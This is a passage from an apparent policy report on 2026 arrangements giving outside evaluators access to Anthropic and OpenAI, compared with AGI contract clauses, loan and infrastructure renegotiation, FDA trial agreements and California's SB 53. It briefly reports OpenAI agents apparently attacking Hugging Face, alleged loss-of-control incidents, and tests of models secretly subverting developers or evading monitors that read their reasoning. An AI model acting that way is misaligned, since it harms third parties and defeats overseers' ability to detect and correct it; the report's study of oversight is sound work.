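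The third condition is transparency. Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings, access and terms of work, and should be able to speak to the company's board without anyone filtering what they say. They should also be free to publish their evidence after a time-limited redaction process. The letter allows redactions to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety.

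The fourth condition protects evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding, for unflattering findings. The fifth requires that evaluators have access equivalent to what senior employees have when doing comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with relevant staff. This access need not include sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

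The letter does not name anyone to settle disputes over redactions. A developer could therefore redact almost any technical detail as intellectual property, and the evaluator could only complain. The letter also contains no request that developers act on what evaluators find, although direct access to the board would make a serious finding harder for managers to hide.

The signatories wanted developers and evaluators to standardise, codify and enforce such conditions. They gave the example of AEF-1, the forum's standard set of terms, and pointed to its early adoption by three non-profit evaluators, METR, SecureBio and Transluce. METR adopted it in its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May, so some standard terms existed before the summer's incidents. Standard terms stop a developer from shopping around only if evaluators refuse to work on worse ones, and the letter contains no promise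 to refuse. People from METR, SecureBio and Transluce signed the letter in a personal capacity, and all three organisations later accepted terms that fell short of it in some respect.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary, and its single page does not explain how the evaluations should work.

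The accord brought in companies that had not made pledges as detailed as Anthropic's. It also gave OpenAI a second promise to measure itself against. A company could satisfy a promise of "independent evaluation" with a short review of a few documents, but such a review would clearly not count as employee-like access.

### Bargaining over publication

Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish. That was less than a month after Amodei publicly rejected such control. The companies feared that evaluators could reveal trade secrets or carry them to rivals. One person said the companies had discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and preventing evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

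Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that the account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while they established a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

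The accounts conflict less than they seem to. A developer can give up the right to approve a whole report and still control much of its content through redactions, especially if it defines confidential information as broadly as OpenAI's earlier contracts did. A contract seen by Reuters bars evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Anthropic's reply also did not rule out strict control over new evaluators.

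By 8 October, the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators had progressed, according to one person familiar with them. Reuters published its report the following week, so the report can't have caused that. The talks may have progressed because Anthropic knew that reporters were asking questions, or because the evaluators bargained well.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. NDTV reported that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed.

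Customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture are off limits to the METR researchers with employee-level access at Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic may redact these three categories, and that it encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

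The most questionable exclusion is architecture. If a new design made a model's written reasoning a poor guide to what it was doing, an evaluator who could not see the design might trust a monitoring system that depends on reading that reasoning. However, the architecture probably contains some of Anthropic's most valuable secrets, and evaluators can do much of their work without it. METR could at least tell readers about this limit on its access.

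METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing.

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish.
- Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may publicly challenge.
- The third combines employee-like access with similar publication rights to the second.

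SecureBio, which works on biological risks, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and better publication rights afterwards. Faculty's partnership was also at an early stage.

### The summer pilot

On 22 October METR and Redwood disclosed the terms of a pilot that had run at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's internal monitoring system. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the devices they used never left the premises.

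OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. Readers therefore could not tell whether the summary left out something serious. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

The pilot started the day after OpenAI discovered that its agents were probably behind the attack on Hugging Face. The parties can hardly have arranged it overnight, so OpenAI had probably agreed to this unusually deep access before it knew about the incident. The pilot's publication terms were worse than those OpenAI offered after the incident.

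### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcements and gives the most detail on the terms for Apollo, which tests whether AI models could secretly work against their developers. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, which may include questions the team could not assess.

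Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

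A separate rule covers what employees tell the team. Suppose an engineer says that managers ignored repeated warnings about a training run. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule guards against publishing claims from employees who are mistaken or know only part of the story. It also gives OpenAI some control over the evidence least likely to appear in official documents.

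OpenAI decides which employees Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with a complaint about management might well keep quiet. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not approved.

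METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within that run and the agreed access. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring. In October, METR had proposed that evaluators ideally get access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. OpenAI conceded in a footnote quoted by Mother Jones that the scope would be "less expansive" than METR's proposal.

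Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, using models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives the public less of a check on the company than Apollo's reports should.

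### The agreements compared

A dash in the table marks a term that the press accounts do not give.

| | OpenAI pilot with METR and Redwood | Anthropic with METR | Anthropic with SecureBio | OpenAI with Apollo | OpenAI with METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Internal monitoring system | Risks, incidents and safety practices | One chapter of a risk report | Four claims about subversion | One training run; alignment tests; help with training |
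| Access | Code and documents, under escort | Similar to internal risk teams | Limited | Selected models, data and records | Varies by assessor |
| Who picks staff to interview | – | Anthropic encourages staff to talk | – | OpenAI | OpenAI, for Transluce |
| Publication | Broad summary | No veto | Needs approval | Two reports | Goodfire will publish some findings |
| Redaction right | Sensitive information | Narrow categories | Covered by approval right | Confidential information, including evidence | – |
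| Right to contest redactions | None; could not disclose them alone | Can question them publicly | – | Can explain their effect on conclusions | – |
| Duration | Three weeks | – | One review | Four months | – |
| Duty to act on findings | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |

Anthropic's agreement with METR comes close to Amodei's pledge. METR has nearly the same access as an employee and controls its own conclusions, and Anthropic's right to redact is a limited exception to publishing "without editorial control". Anthropic has not kept the pledge as closely with SecureBio, which must get approval to publish. Anthropic could reply that the pledge applies to embedded evaluation, while SecureBio carried out a narrow review. But if only one organisation receives the promised terms, the public depends heavily on that organisation's judgement.

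The summer pilot preceded the pledges, so OpenAI did not break them by offering less than they promised. The November agreements allow some editorial independence. Apollo draws its own conclusions and can warn readers about missing evidence. METR's freedom to choose its experiments is also valuable.

None of the four agreements provides the employee-like access that Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. This is a serious gap because an assessor could learn a lot from concerns that engineers share with colleagues but that never reach a formal report.

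OpenAI has linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord, without mentioning Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz thinks the agreements may well satisfy the accord but clearly fall short of the pledge. OpenAI has not formally withdrawn the pledge, but a company that reports its progress only against the weaker of two promises can let the stronger one lapse without announcing it.

As reported, neither pledge required the company to act on an evaluator's findings. Even under the Anthropic agreement, METR could publish a conclusion that a model was too dangerous to use, and Anthropic could still use it. Unless the company's safety framework made such a finding a trigger for action, the finding would influence the company mainly through the reactions of customers, employees and governments.

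### Trade secrets and missing standards

Developers have secrets to protect. An evaluator who works at several companies could accidentally pass on a training method, and a company preparing to go public has even more reason to worry. Evaluators can also be hacked. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

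These risks justify secure devices, confidentiality agreements and some redactions. They are a weaker reason for a developer to choose which employees an evaluator can interview, because the developer could still bar the evaluator from publishing any secrets it hears. Hearing a secret may itself create a risk, but OpenAI already gives assessors some source code and unreleased models, which are probably more sensitive than most conversations.

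OpenAI also says that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that this is only a first phase, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions had been public for two months by then, so OpenAI had a detailed proposal to consider, although nobody had tested it on a large scale. Starting small also makes sense when both sides are learning how to handle sensitive systems. This justification will be harder to accept if the second phase has the same limits.

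Critics object to the developers' control over the process as well as to the narrow access. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can often approve each member of the assessors' teams, and argues that an independent investigation would not give the company the final say over so much of its scope. Mother Jones's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the objection is based on terms that OpenAI and the assessors have published.

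Anthropic compares its agreement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison fits the evaluator's office space and long-term access, but not its authority. Bank inspectors work for a regulator that the bank did not choose and that can order it to change its practices.

### What evaluators have to gain and lose

To protect its future access, an evaluator might give up a contractual right. METR and Redwood have acknowledged a related concern. They told readers that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the Hugging Face report. That influence did not require a threat from OpenAI. METR and Redwood may have been right to consider the risk, but readers can't tell how much milder it made the report.

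Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence and a former US science envoy for AI, makes the same point about evaluators more generally. She says they know they have to give something up for privileged access, whether or not anyone tells them.

Anthropic's tiers may add to this pressure. After SecureBio completes its review, Anthropic will consider whether to give it better terms. This is a reasonable way for Anthropic to find out whether a new evaluator is careful with secrets, but the evaluator is also trying to earn a higher tier from the company it is reviewing. Anthropic could reduce the problem by publishing its standards for moving up a tier in advance, such as competent methods and no leaks, and letting someone outside the company apply them.

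Payment can also bias evaluators. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the results. This removes the most direct incentive to write a favorable report, but an evaluator may still worry that it will lose the next contract if its report is harsh.

Anthropic will pay Accenture for its evaluation work, and the two have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the partnership conflicts with the AI Evaluator Forum's condition on other significant business. Accenture could lose much more than an evaluation fee if it fell out with Anthropic. Goodfire's independence is harder to assess. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that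 Goodfire turned it down. This suggests Goodfire is not desperate to please OpenAI, but it is still awkward for an independent evaluator to review a company that might buy it.

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies have given it access and free use of their models. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it depends on developers much more for access than for money.

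Evaluators also have a reason to resist developers. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. A developer gains little from the approval of an evaluator that everyone thinks is under its control. This should strengthen the bargaining position of a well-known evaluator like METR, and may help explain why Anthropic offered METR better terms than it offered SecureBio. But in November METR accepted narrower access at OpenAI than it had received at Anthropic in October, perhaps because some access seemed better than none.

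### What the bargaining shows about timing

The summer's incidents probably led Anthropic and OpenAI to offer external evaluators better terms. Before July, METR's work inside a developer could involve one person for three weeks. By October it had six people at Anthropic, with company computers and without the kind of set scope the earlier exercise had. OpenAI moved from escorted visits and a broad public summary to several longer assessments with fuller reports. Evaluators secured these terms only after the incidents, which suggests that safeguards are not easiest to obtain before anyone has seen a danger.

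However, some of the improvement might have happened without the incidents. Access was already growing before them, as the March exercise at Anthropic and the planning of OpenAI's pilot indicate, and evaluators had become more experienced and better funded.

A serious incident can also make a developer more guarded. OpenAI's agents had carried out the most prominent attack, yet OpenAI offered narrower access than Anthropic. California sued OpenAI in the week of the November announcement, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Such a lawsuit gives a company reason to worry about what an evaluator might find in its internal messages. The suit itself may not have influenced OpenAI's terms, which were presumably negotiated earlier, but litigation was foreseeable after the summer. With only two companies to compare, differences in their leaders' attitudes could explain the difference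 in access just as well.

The pledges were later commitments, since both chief executives made them after the incidents. But they made them before either company had worked out what employee-like access would involve. As in the worked example, the reward came first. Amodei and Altman received public credit on 12 September, and their companies then had to decide who could read which code, speak to which engineers and publish which facts. Both companies found, without needing a new test result, that they had promised more than they were comfortable with.

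The promises still had some effect. Reporters could ask Anthropic why it was seeking editorial control that Amodei had rejected, and Anthropic's eventual agreement with METR was close to his position. Critics could likewise hold OpenAI to Altman's promise of "employee-like access". If he had promised only "deeper collaboration", the November agreements would have looked like a success.

The companies could have avoided much of the later argument by specifying in the pledges how long redactions could take, who would settle disputes about them, and whether evaluators could approach any employee. They could have used AEF-1 as a starting point. Such terms would have been harder to retreat from than a general promise, and public attention was strongest when the companies made the pledges. Apollo's four months should end around March 2027. If OpenAI then widens access without another incident prompting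 it, that will support its description of the agreements as a first phase.

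## Binding contracts that turn on a future event

The agreements with evaluators are too recent to show how a contract holds up over several years. Companies in other fields have long signed enforceable contracts whose terms depend on something nobody knows yet, such as whether a borrower will prosper or a drug will work. One important AI contract also worked this way, although it protected commercial rights, not public safety.

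### The clause about artificial general intelligence

When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies to cover its costs. OpenAI's charter defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had achieved AGI, according to VentureBeat, and Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover an AGI system.

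The AGI threshold was hard to observe. *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, a column in the Bangladeshi newspaper The Daily Star, asks whether anyone could measure it without deploying the system, and notes that the economic value of many jobs is hard to define. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, cites a report that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in 2023 to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

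This test measured earning power more than intelligence. It was also less precise than it looked, because it referred to the ability to generate profits, so the companies might still have had to agree on a forecast. The test made the trigger seem remote, which suited Microsoft. According to The Decoder, OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029.

In 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure its for-profit arm. Microsoft withheld approval because it wanted to remove the AGI clause, according to a report cited in The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*. The talks took nearly a year and were the main obstacle to the restructuring. Fortune (2025) judged that Microsoft appeared to have won significant concessions. The clause survived in a weaker form, which OpenAI (2025) described that October, until the companies removed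 it the following April.

| | Before October 2025 | October 2025 agreement | April 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that AGI has arrived | OpenAI's board | OpenAI declares it and an expert panel verifies it | No longer matters |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Pre-AGI technology only | Through 2032, including models after AGI | Through 2032, but not exclusive |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Commercial terms cover pre-AGI technology only | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |

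The October agreement gave an independent panel a role because OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI too early. A declaration could end its payments to Microsoft, which were about 20 percent of its revenue. If OpenAI's sales reached $50 billion a year, ending the payments would save it $10 billion a year. The companies did not explain how the panel would work or what definition of AGI it would use, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

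The October panel could only verify a declaration OpenAI had already made. A developer would rather not declare its model dangerous, so a similar panel would do little for safety unless it could also open an inquiry itself.

In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that the definition of AGI and the process for confirming it were unchanged, but two months later they dropped both. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, the new talks began because OpenAI planned to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft thought might breach their contract. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". It also gained the right to sell through any cloud provider.

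Both companies gained from this amendment. Microsoft "gave up exclusivity in return for certainty", according to a person familiar with its position quoted in The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026). Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue from selling OpenAI's models.

Neither revision followed a discovery about how close OpenAI was to AGI. OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval for its restructuring in 2025 and wanted more freedom to sell its products in 2026. Microsoft could use both occasions to protect itself against the clause. A developer and a government customer could similarly trade away a safeguard in a deal over price or computing power, without learning anything new about the model.

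The companies could replace the AGI trigger with fixed dates because they were mainly dividing money and commercial rights. Dates are much easier to enforce than a disputed definition of intelligence. But a safety contract can't do the same, because a model might become dangerous well before the chosen date or long after it.

The original clause might also have benefited the public. It excluded OpenAI's most powerful future systems from the licence held by Microsoft, its largest investor, while OpenAI's nonprofit board was supposed to ensure that AGI benefited everyone. Under the October agreement, Microsoft could use models developed after AGI "with appropriate safety guardrails", a phrase the announcement does not define. It is unclear whether the public is worse off, but it was not a party to the contract and could not insist on the original terms.

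### Why banks and borrowers keep changing their loans

Large companies and their banks change loan agreements so often that a signed loan is better seen as a starting point for later talks. Roberts and Sufi (2009), in *Renegotiation of financial contracts*, followed 1,000 loan agreements that US public companies signed between 1996 and 2005. They searched each company's later filings for the first change to the amount, interest rate or repayment date. They did not count changes that the original contract prescribed, such as a higher rate after a credit downgrade, as renegotiation.

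Borrowers and lenders renegotiated 75 percent of the agreements before they were due to end. The figure was over 90 percent for loans with terms longer than one year, and 96 percent for those longer than three. On average, they renegotiated before half the term had passed.

The changes were also large. The average loan was for $450 million over 3.3 years, at an interest rate 1.62 percentage points above a benchmark. Renegotiation changed the amount by an average of $193 million, the term by 2.1 years and the rate by 0.64 percentage points, counting increases and decreases alike.

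These figures leave out later rounds of talks and changes that left the three main terms alone. Roberts later found, in *The Role of Dynamic Renegotiation and Asymmetric Information in Financial Contracting*, that the parties to a typical bank loan renegotiate it five times, or about every nine months. Smaller borrowers may renegotiate less often. Regulatory data on the largest US banks, which also cover companies that borrow from a single bank, show that the parties modified 42 percent of loans at least once.

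Fewer than 18 percent of the renegotiations in the 1,000 agreements were linked, even indirectly, to a missed payment or a breached covenant (a condition in the loan, such as a limit on debt). More often, the parties renegotiated after learning something new about the borrower or the market. A borrower whose assets had grown, or whose debts had fallen relative to its assets, was more likely to get extra credit or a lower interest rate.

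Such renegotiation makes good use of new information. When a company becomes a safer borrower, its old interest rate is higher than its risk justifies, and the bank can offer a lower rate and still make a profit. But bargaining power also affects the result. Roberts and Sufi found that borrowers got better terms when it became cheaper for them to raise money from shareholders, because they could more credibly threaten to repay the bank and leave. In economic downturns, lenders tended to reduce credit and charge more.

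Banks have a strong reason to be careful about relaxing loan terms, because they may lose their own money if the borrower fails. But most of the harm from wrongly waiving an AI safeguard would fall on the public. The loan evidence therefore supports flexible contracts mainly where the party that agrees to a change will bear the consequences.

The loan evidence also casts doubt on the idea that requiring more parties to approve a waiver would make a commitment harder to loosen. Changes to the main terms of a loan often require every lender's agreement, yet the number of lenders had little to do with whether a renegotiation took place. This may be because the lenders all want to be repaid and so tend to accept the same changes. Similarly, requiring three evaluators to approve a waiver would give the public little extra protection if all three depended on the developer for access. Adding one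 party with different interests would protect the public more.

#### Automatic terms as a starting point

Some loan contracts contain a pricing grid, which automatically raises the interest rate when the borrower's finances deteriorate. On the average loan above, the margin over the benchmark costs the borrower about $7.3 million a year, so a grid that doubled the margin would add the same amount again.

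Under the grid, a borrower in trouble may ask the bank for relief, and the bank can ask for something in return. Without it, the borrower would want to keep its original low rate and would have no reason to renegotiate. Roberts and Sufi found that after a fall in cash flow, borrowers with a grid based on cash flow were more likely to agree to less credit and a higher rate. Grids gave the lender a stronger position in renegotiation but did not prevent it.

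An AI contract could do the same by automatically tightening safeguards as soon as a model gets a worrying test score. The developer would then have to persuade the evaluator to relax them, rather than the evaluator having to persuade the developer to add them. The use of such terms in real contracts is evidence for keeping safeguards on during a dispute. However, banks can base a grid on audited accounts, and AI evaluators have no measure of danger that is nearly as reliable.

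### Concessions and captive governments

Renegotiation has a much worse record in infrastructure. Under a concession, a government gives a private company the right to run a service, such as a water system or toll road, and earn money from it, usually for many years. *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions* (Guasch, 2004) uses data on more than 1,000 concessions that governments in Latin America and the Caribbean awarded between 1985 and 2000. The table gives the renegotiation rates for two sectors as reported in *Renegotiations* (2014), which also covers Chile. The last two rows use later data on partnerships between governments and private companies from GI Hub, an infrastructure organisation.

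| Projects | Share renegotiated |
|---|---|
| Latin American water concessions | 74.4% |
| Latin American transport concessions | 54.4% |
| Chilean public works concessions, 1992–2005 | 47 of 50 by 2006 |
| Later partnerships, all sectors | 33% |
| Later partnerships, transport | 42% |

The later figures understate how common renegotiation is, because many of the projects were still young. GI Hub estimates that governments and companies had renegotiated almost 20 percent of ongoing partnerships by their fourth year and 45 percent by their tenth. In a narrower set of 307 Latin American water and transport projects in five countries, the parties renegotiated 162, on average about three and a half years into the contract.

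Guasch believes that some renegotiation is desirable and that most of the concessions improved service and efficiency. But he found that a significant number of renegotiations seemed opportunistic, and that both governments and companies were responsible. Once a company has built a water network, it can't move the pipes elsewhere, so the government may be tempted to force down its prices. The company can also take advantage of the government, because it is hard to replace and knows far more about its own costs.

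A hypothetical example shows the difference between a justified price increase and an exploitative one. An operator agrees to run a service for 100 a year, which just covers its costs. A currency crisis then raises the cost of running the service to 115 for any operator. Replacing the operator would cost the government the equivalent of another 20 a year.

The government would therefore pay up to 135 to keep the current operator. The new information justifies an increase of 15, because any company would lose money at a lower price. If the operator gets more than that, it is profiting from the government's lack of a good alternative. A regulator who checks the operator's accounts can tell how much of a rise from 100 to 130 was justified, but someone who sees only the two prices can't.

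Companies can plan from the start to exploit this. An operator with costs of 100 could bid 85, beat an honest competitor who bid 100, and later demand up to 120 even if its costs had not changed. Guasch lists aggressive bidding among the causes of renegotiation and argues for the "sanctity of the bid", which means holding companies to their winning offers. AI developers could likewise promise strict safeguards to win a government contract, then ask to loosen them once officials depended on the product.

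The people who pay for a renegotiation may have no part in it. After Mexico renegotiated the contracts for highways it had privatised in the late 1980s, its taxpayers had to pay more than $8 billion. Some of the projects may have needed more money for good reasons, so the total does not measure how much of the payment was unjustified.

Governments also start renegotiations. *Concessions of Infrastructure in Latin America* distinguishes renegotiations that can benefit both sides from those that only shift money from one to the other. In the 307 projects, renegotiation depended partly on whether a regulator was already in place when the government awarded the concession. Contracts with price caps were prone to renegotiation. A price cap limits what an operator may charge and leaves it to bear unexpected costs, so a bad year gives it a strong reason to ask for new terms.

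Governments could also become too dependent on an AI developer to switch easily. Suppose a tax authority has rebuilt its systems around one company's model, and moving to another would take a year. The developer then asks to drop an outside safety test for the next version. If new evidence shows that the test is useless, even an agency free to change suppliers should agree. But if only an agency that can't switch would agree, the developer is exploiting its position.

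The comparison with water companies may understate the AI developer's advantage. A water company can't move its network to another city, which gives the government some leverage, but an AI developer can sell the same model to other customers. However, an agency can design its software to work with two suppliers, which is rarely possible with water. Keeping a second supplier would do more to protect the safeguards than signing a long contract with a single supplier.

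### Drug trials agreed before and after approval

Drug regulation resembles AI safety more closely, because patients bear most of the harm from a bad drug and a regulator can keep it off the market. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can agree with a company on a trial's design before the trial produces any data, or approve a drug early if the company agrees to complete another trial later.

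In a special protocol assessment, a company sends the FDA its plan for a trial, including what it will measure and how it will analyse the results. The FDA and the company can then agree that the design is good enough to support an application for approval. The agreement does not guarantee approval, because the trial may fail or reveal serious side effects. But the company knows what evidence it has to produce, and it can't choose an easier measure after seeing the results.

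Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the company can't change the agreement alone after the trial starts. The FDA can change it only with the company's written consent, or if the director of the FDA division reviewing the drug decides that a "substantial scientific issue" essential to judging the drug's safety or effectiveness has emerged since testing began.

The FDA used this power in October 2013 against Amarin, the maker of Vascepa, a purified fish-oil drug. The agency had agreed to a trial called ANCHOR that measured whether the drug lowered triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. Vascepa did lower them, but large trials of other drugs had meanwhile cast doubt on whether lowering triglycerides prevented heart attacks. The FDA withdrew the agreement, and Amarin lost its chance of early access to a much larger market.

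A larger Amarin trial later found 25 percent fewer major cardiovascular events among patients taking Vascepa, and the FDA approved the wider use in 2019. The FDA did not have that evidence in 2013, so the result does not show that its earlier decision was wrong. The agency had used new information for a legitimate purpose, although some patients who could have benefited had to wait. An AI contract could similarly let an evaluator replace a test that new research had discredited, as long as it required the evaluator to publish its scientific reasons.

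#### Trials promised after approval

Since 1992 the FDA has been able to give drugs for serious diseases accelerated approval based on an early sign that they are likely to help. A cancer drug might qualify by shrinking tumours before anyone knows whether it helps patients live longer. The company usually has to run a confirmatory trial to find out, but it can sell the drug in the meantime.

That weakens the company's incentive to finish the trial. Suppose a drug earns 100 a year and has a 40 percent chance of failing its confirmatory trial. If failure would end sales, each year of delay is worth an average of 40 to the company, plus whatever it saves by postponing the work. A company confident in its drug may still want to finish, because good results could persuade more doctors to prescribe it.

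In 2022, the US health department's inspector general reviewed 278 accelerated drug approvals. Companies had not completed the confirmatory trials for 104 of them, and 35 of these had at least one trial past its original completion date. Companies and their investors gained from continued sales during the delays, while patients could benefit only if the drugs worked.

The FDA could withdraw a drug, but often took years to do so. In 2011 it approved Makena, a drug intended to prevent premature births. The confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the FDA did not withdraw approval until 2023, after the company had contested the withdrawal.

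Congress strengthened the FDA's position in December 2022 with the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Companies must report their progress about every six months, and the FDA has a faster procedure for withdrawing approval. In draft guidance published in January 2025, the agency said it would generally expect patient enrollment to have started before it considered a trial under way.

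Comparing the two kinds of drug agreement can't cleanly show whether early promises are more reliable, because the company's incentives also differ. Under a special protocol assessment, the company has to finish the trial before it can sell the drug for that use. After accelerated approval, it can earn money from the drug while the trial is incomplete. This difference may matter more than how much anyone knew when the parties made the agreement.

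This supports requiring AI developers to complete essential safeguards and tests before they release a model, instead of accepting a promise to do so afterwards. A regulator has most leverage while the developer still needs its permission. If the regulator allows an early release, it should make continued sales depend on progress on the remaining work and be able to stop sales quickly.

Starting a study early is not always enough. Makena's confirmatory trial began in 2009, before the drug's approval, but took about another decade to produce results. Recruiting American women became difficult once they could get the drug without the risk of receiving a placebo. A developer that releases a model before finishing a study of its dangers could likewise find it harder to recruit a comparison group of volunteers who had not already used the model.

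## What the law fixes and what it lets developers change

AI developers can release a new model in the United States or the European Union without permission comparable to the FDA approval a drug company needs to sell a drug. Legislators have instead set penalties for ignoring the safety frameworks that developers were already publishing. Developers still write these frameworks and can change them.

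### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing and the risks of using models internally.

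SB 53 turns a developer's voluntary policy into a legal duty by requiring the developer to "comply with" it. However, the law specifies little beyond the names of the ten subjects the policy must cover. For instance, a developer has to describe how it uses outside testers, but could presumably write that it uses them when it sees fit. The law sets no minimum level of safety and does not stop a developer from lowering its own.

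A developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not define the term (DLA Piper, 2025), so the developer makes the first judgement about whether a change needs explaining. Because the explanation can come after the change, a developer could loosen a safeguard on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and publish its reasons on 31 March. This is harder to hide because the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, and of the steps it took to follow its framework, no later than the day it releases a new model.

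A justification explains why a framework changed, but it need not list everything that changed. *Silent Revision* found that silent changes did not become rarer after SB 53 took effect. It proposes also requiring developers to list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A redline would satisfy this requirement.

SB 53 does more to deter quiet breaches than open revisions. A developer that leaves a promise on its website and ignores it, or interprets a trigger too much in its own favor, now risks a penalty. Only the attorney general can sue for that penalty, so a decision not to sue in effect excuses the breach. California has financial reasons to be lenient. The state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, which helped turn its budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges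 it endangered the public* (2026).

SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against staff responsible for managing the most serious risks for reporting a suspected violation to the attorney general, which could help the attorney general find breaches. But the law gives way to federal laws that override it and to federal contracts that strictly conflict with it. A developer and a federal agency could therefore sometimes agree to set aside a duty under SB 53 without California's consent.

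The law also leaves unclear which promises it covers. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its main policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Zhu notes that the compliance document follows SB 53's wording closely and adds a changelog, but Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so outsiders can't check the changelog against them. If only the compliance document counts, Anthropic could break a promise in its main policy without violating SB 53. The attorney general could argue that the legal definition of a framework covers any documented "technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, which would include both documents.

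### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) copies much of SB 53, including the 30-day rule, but requires slightly more precision because developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject.

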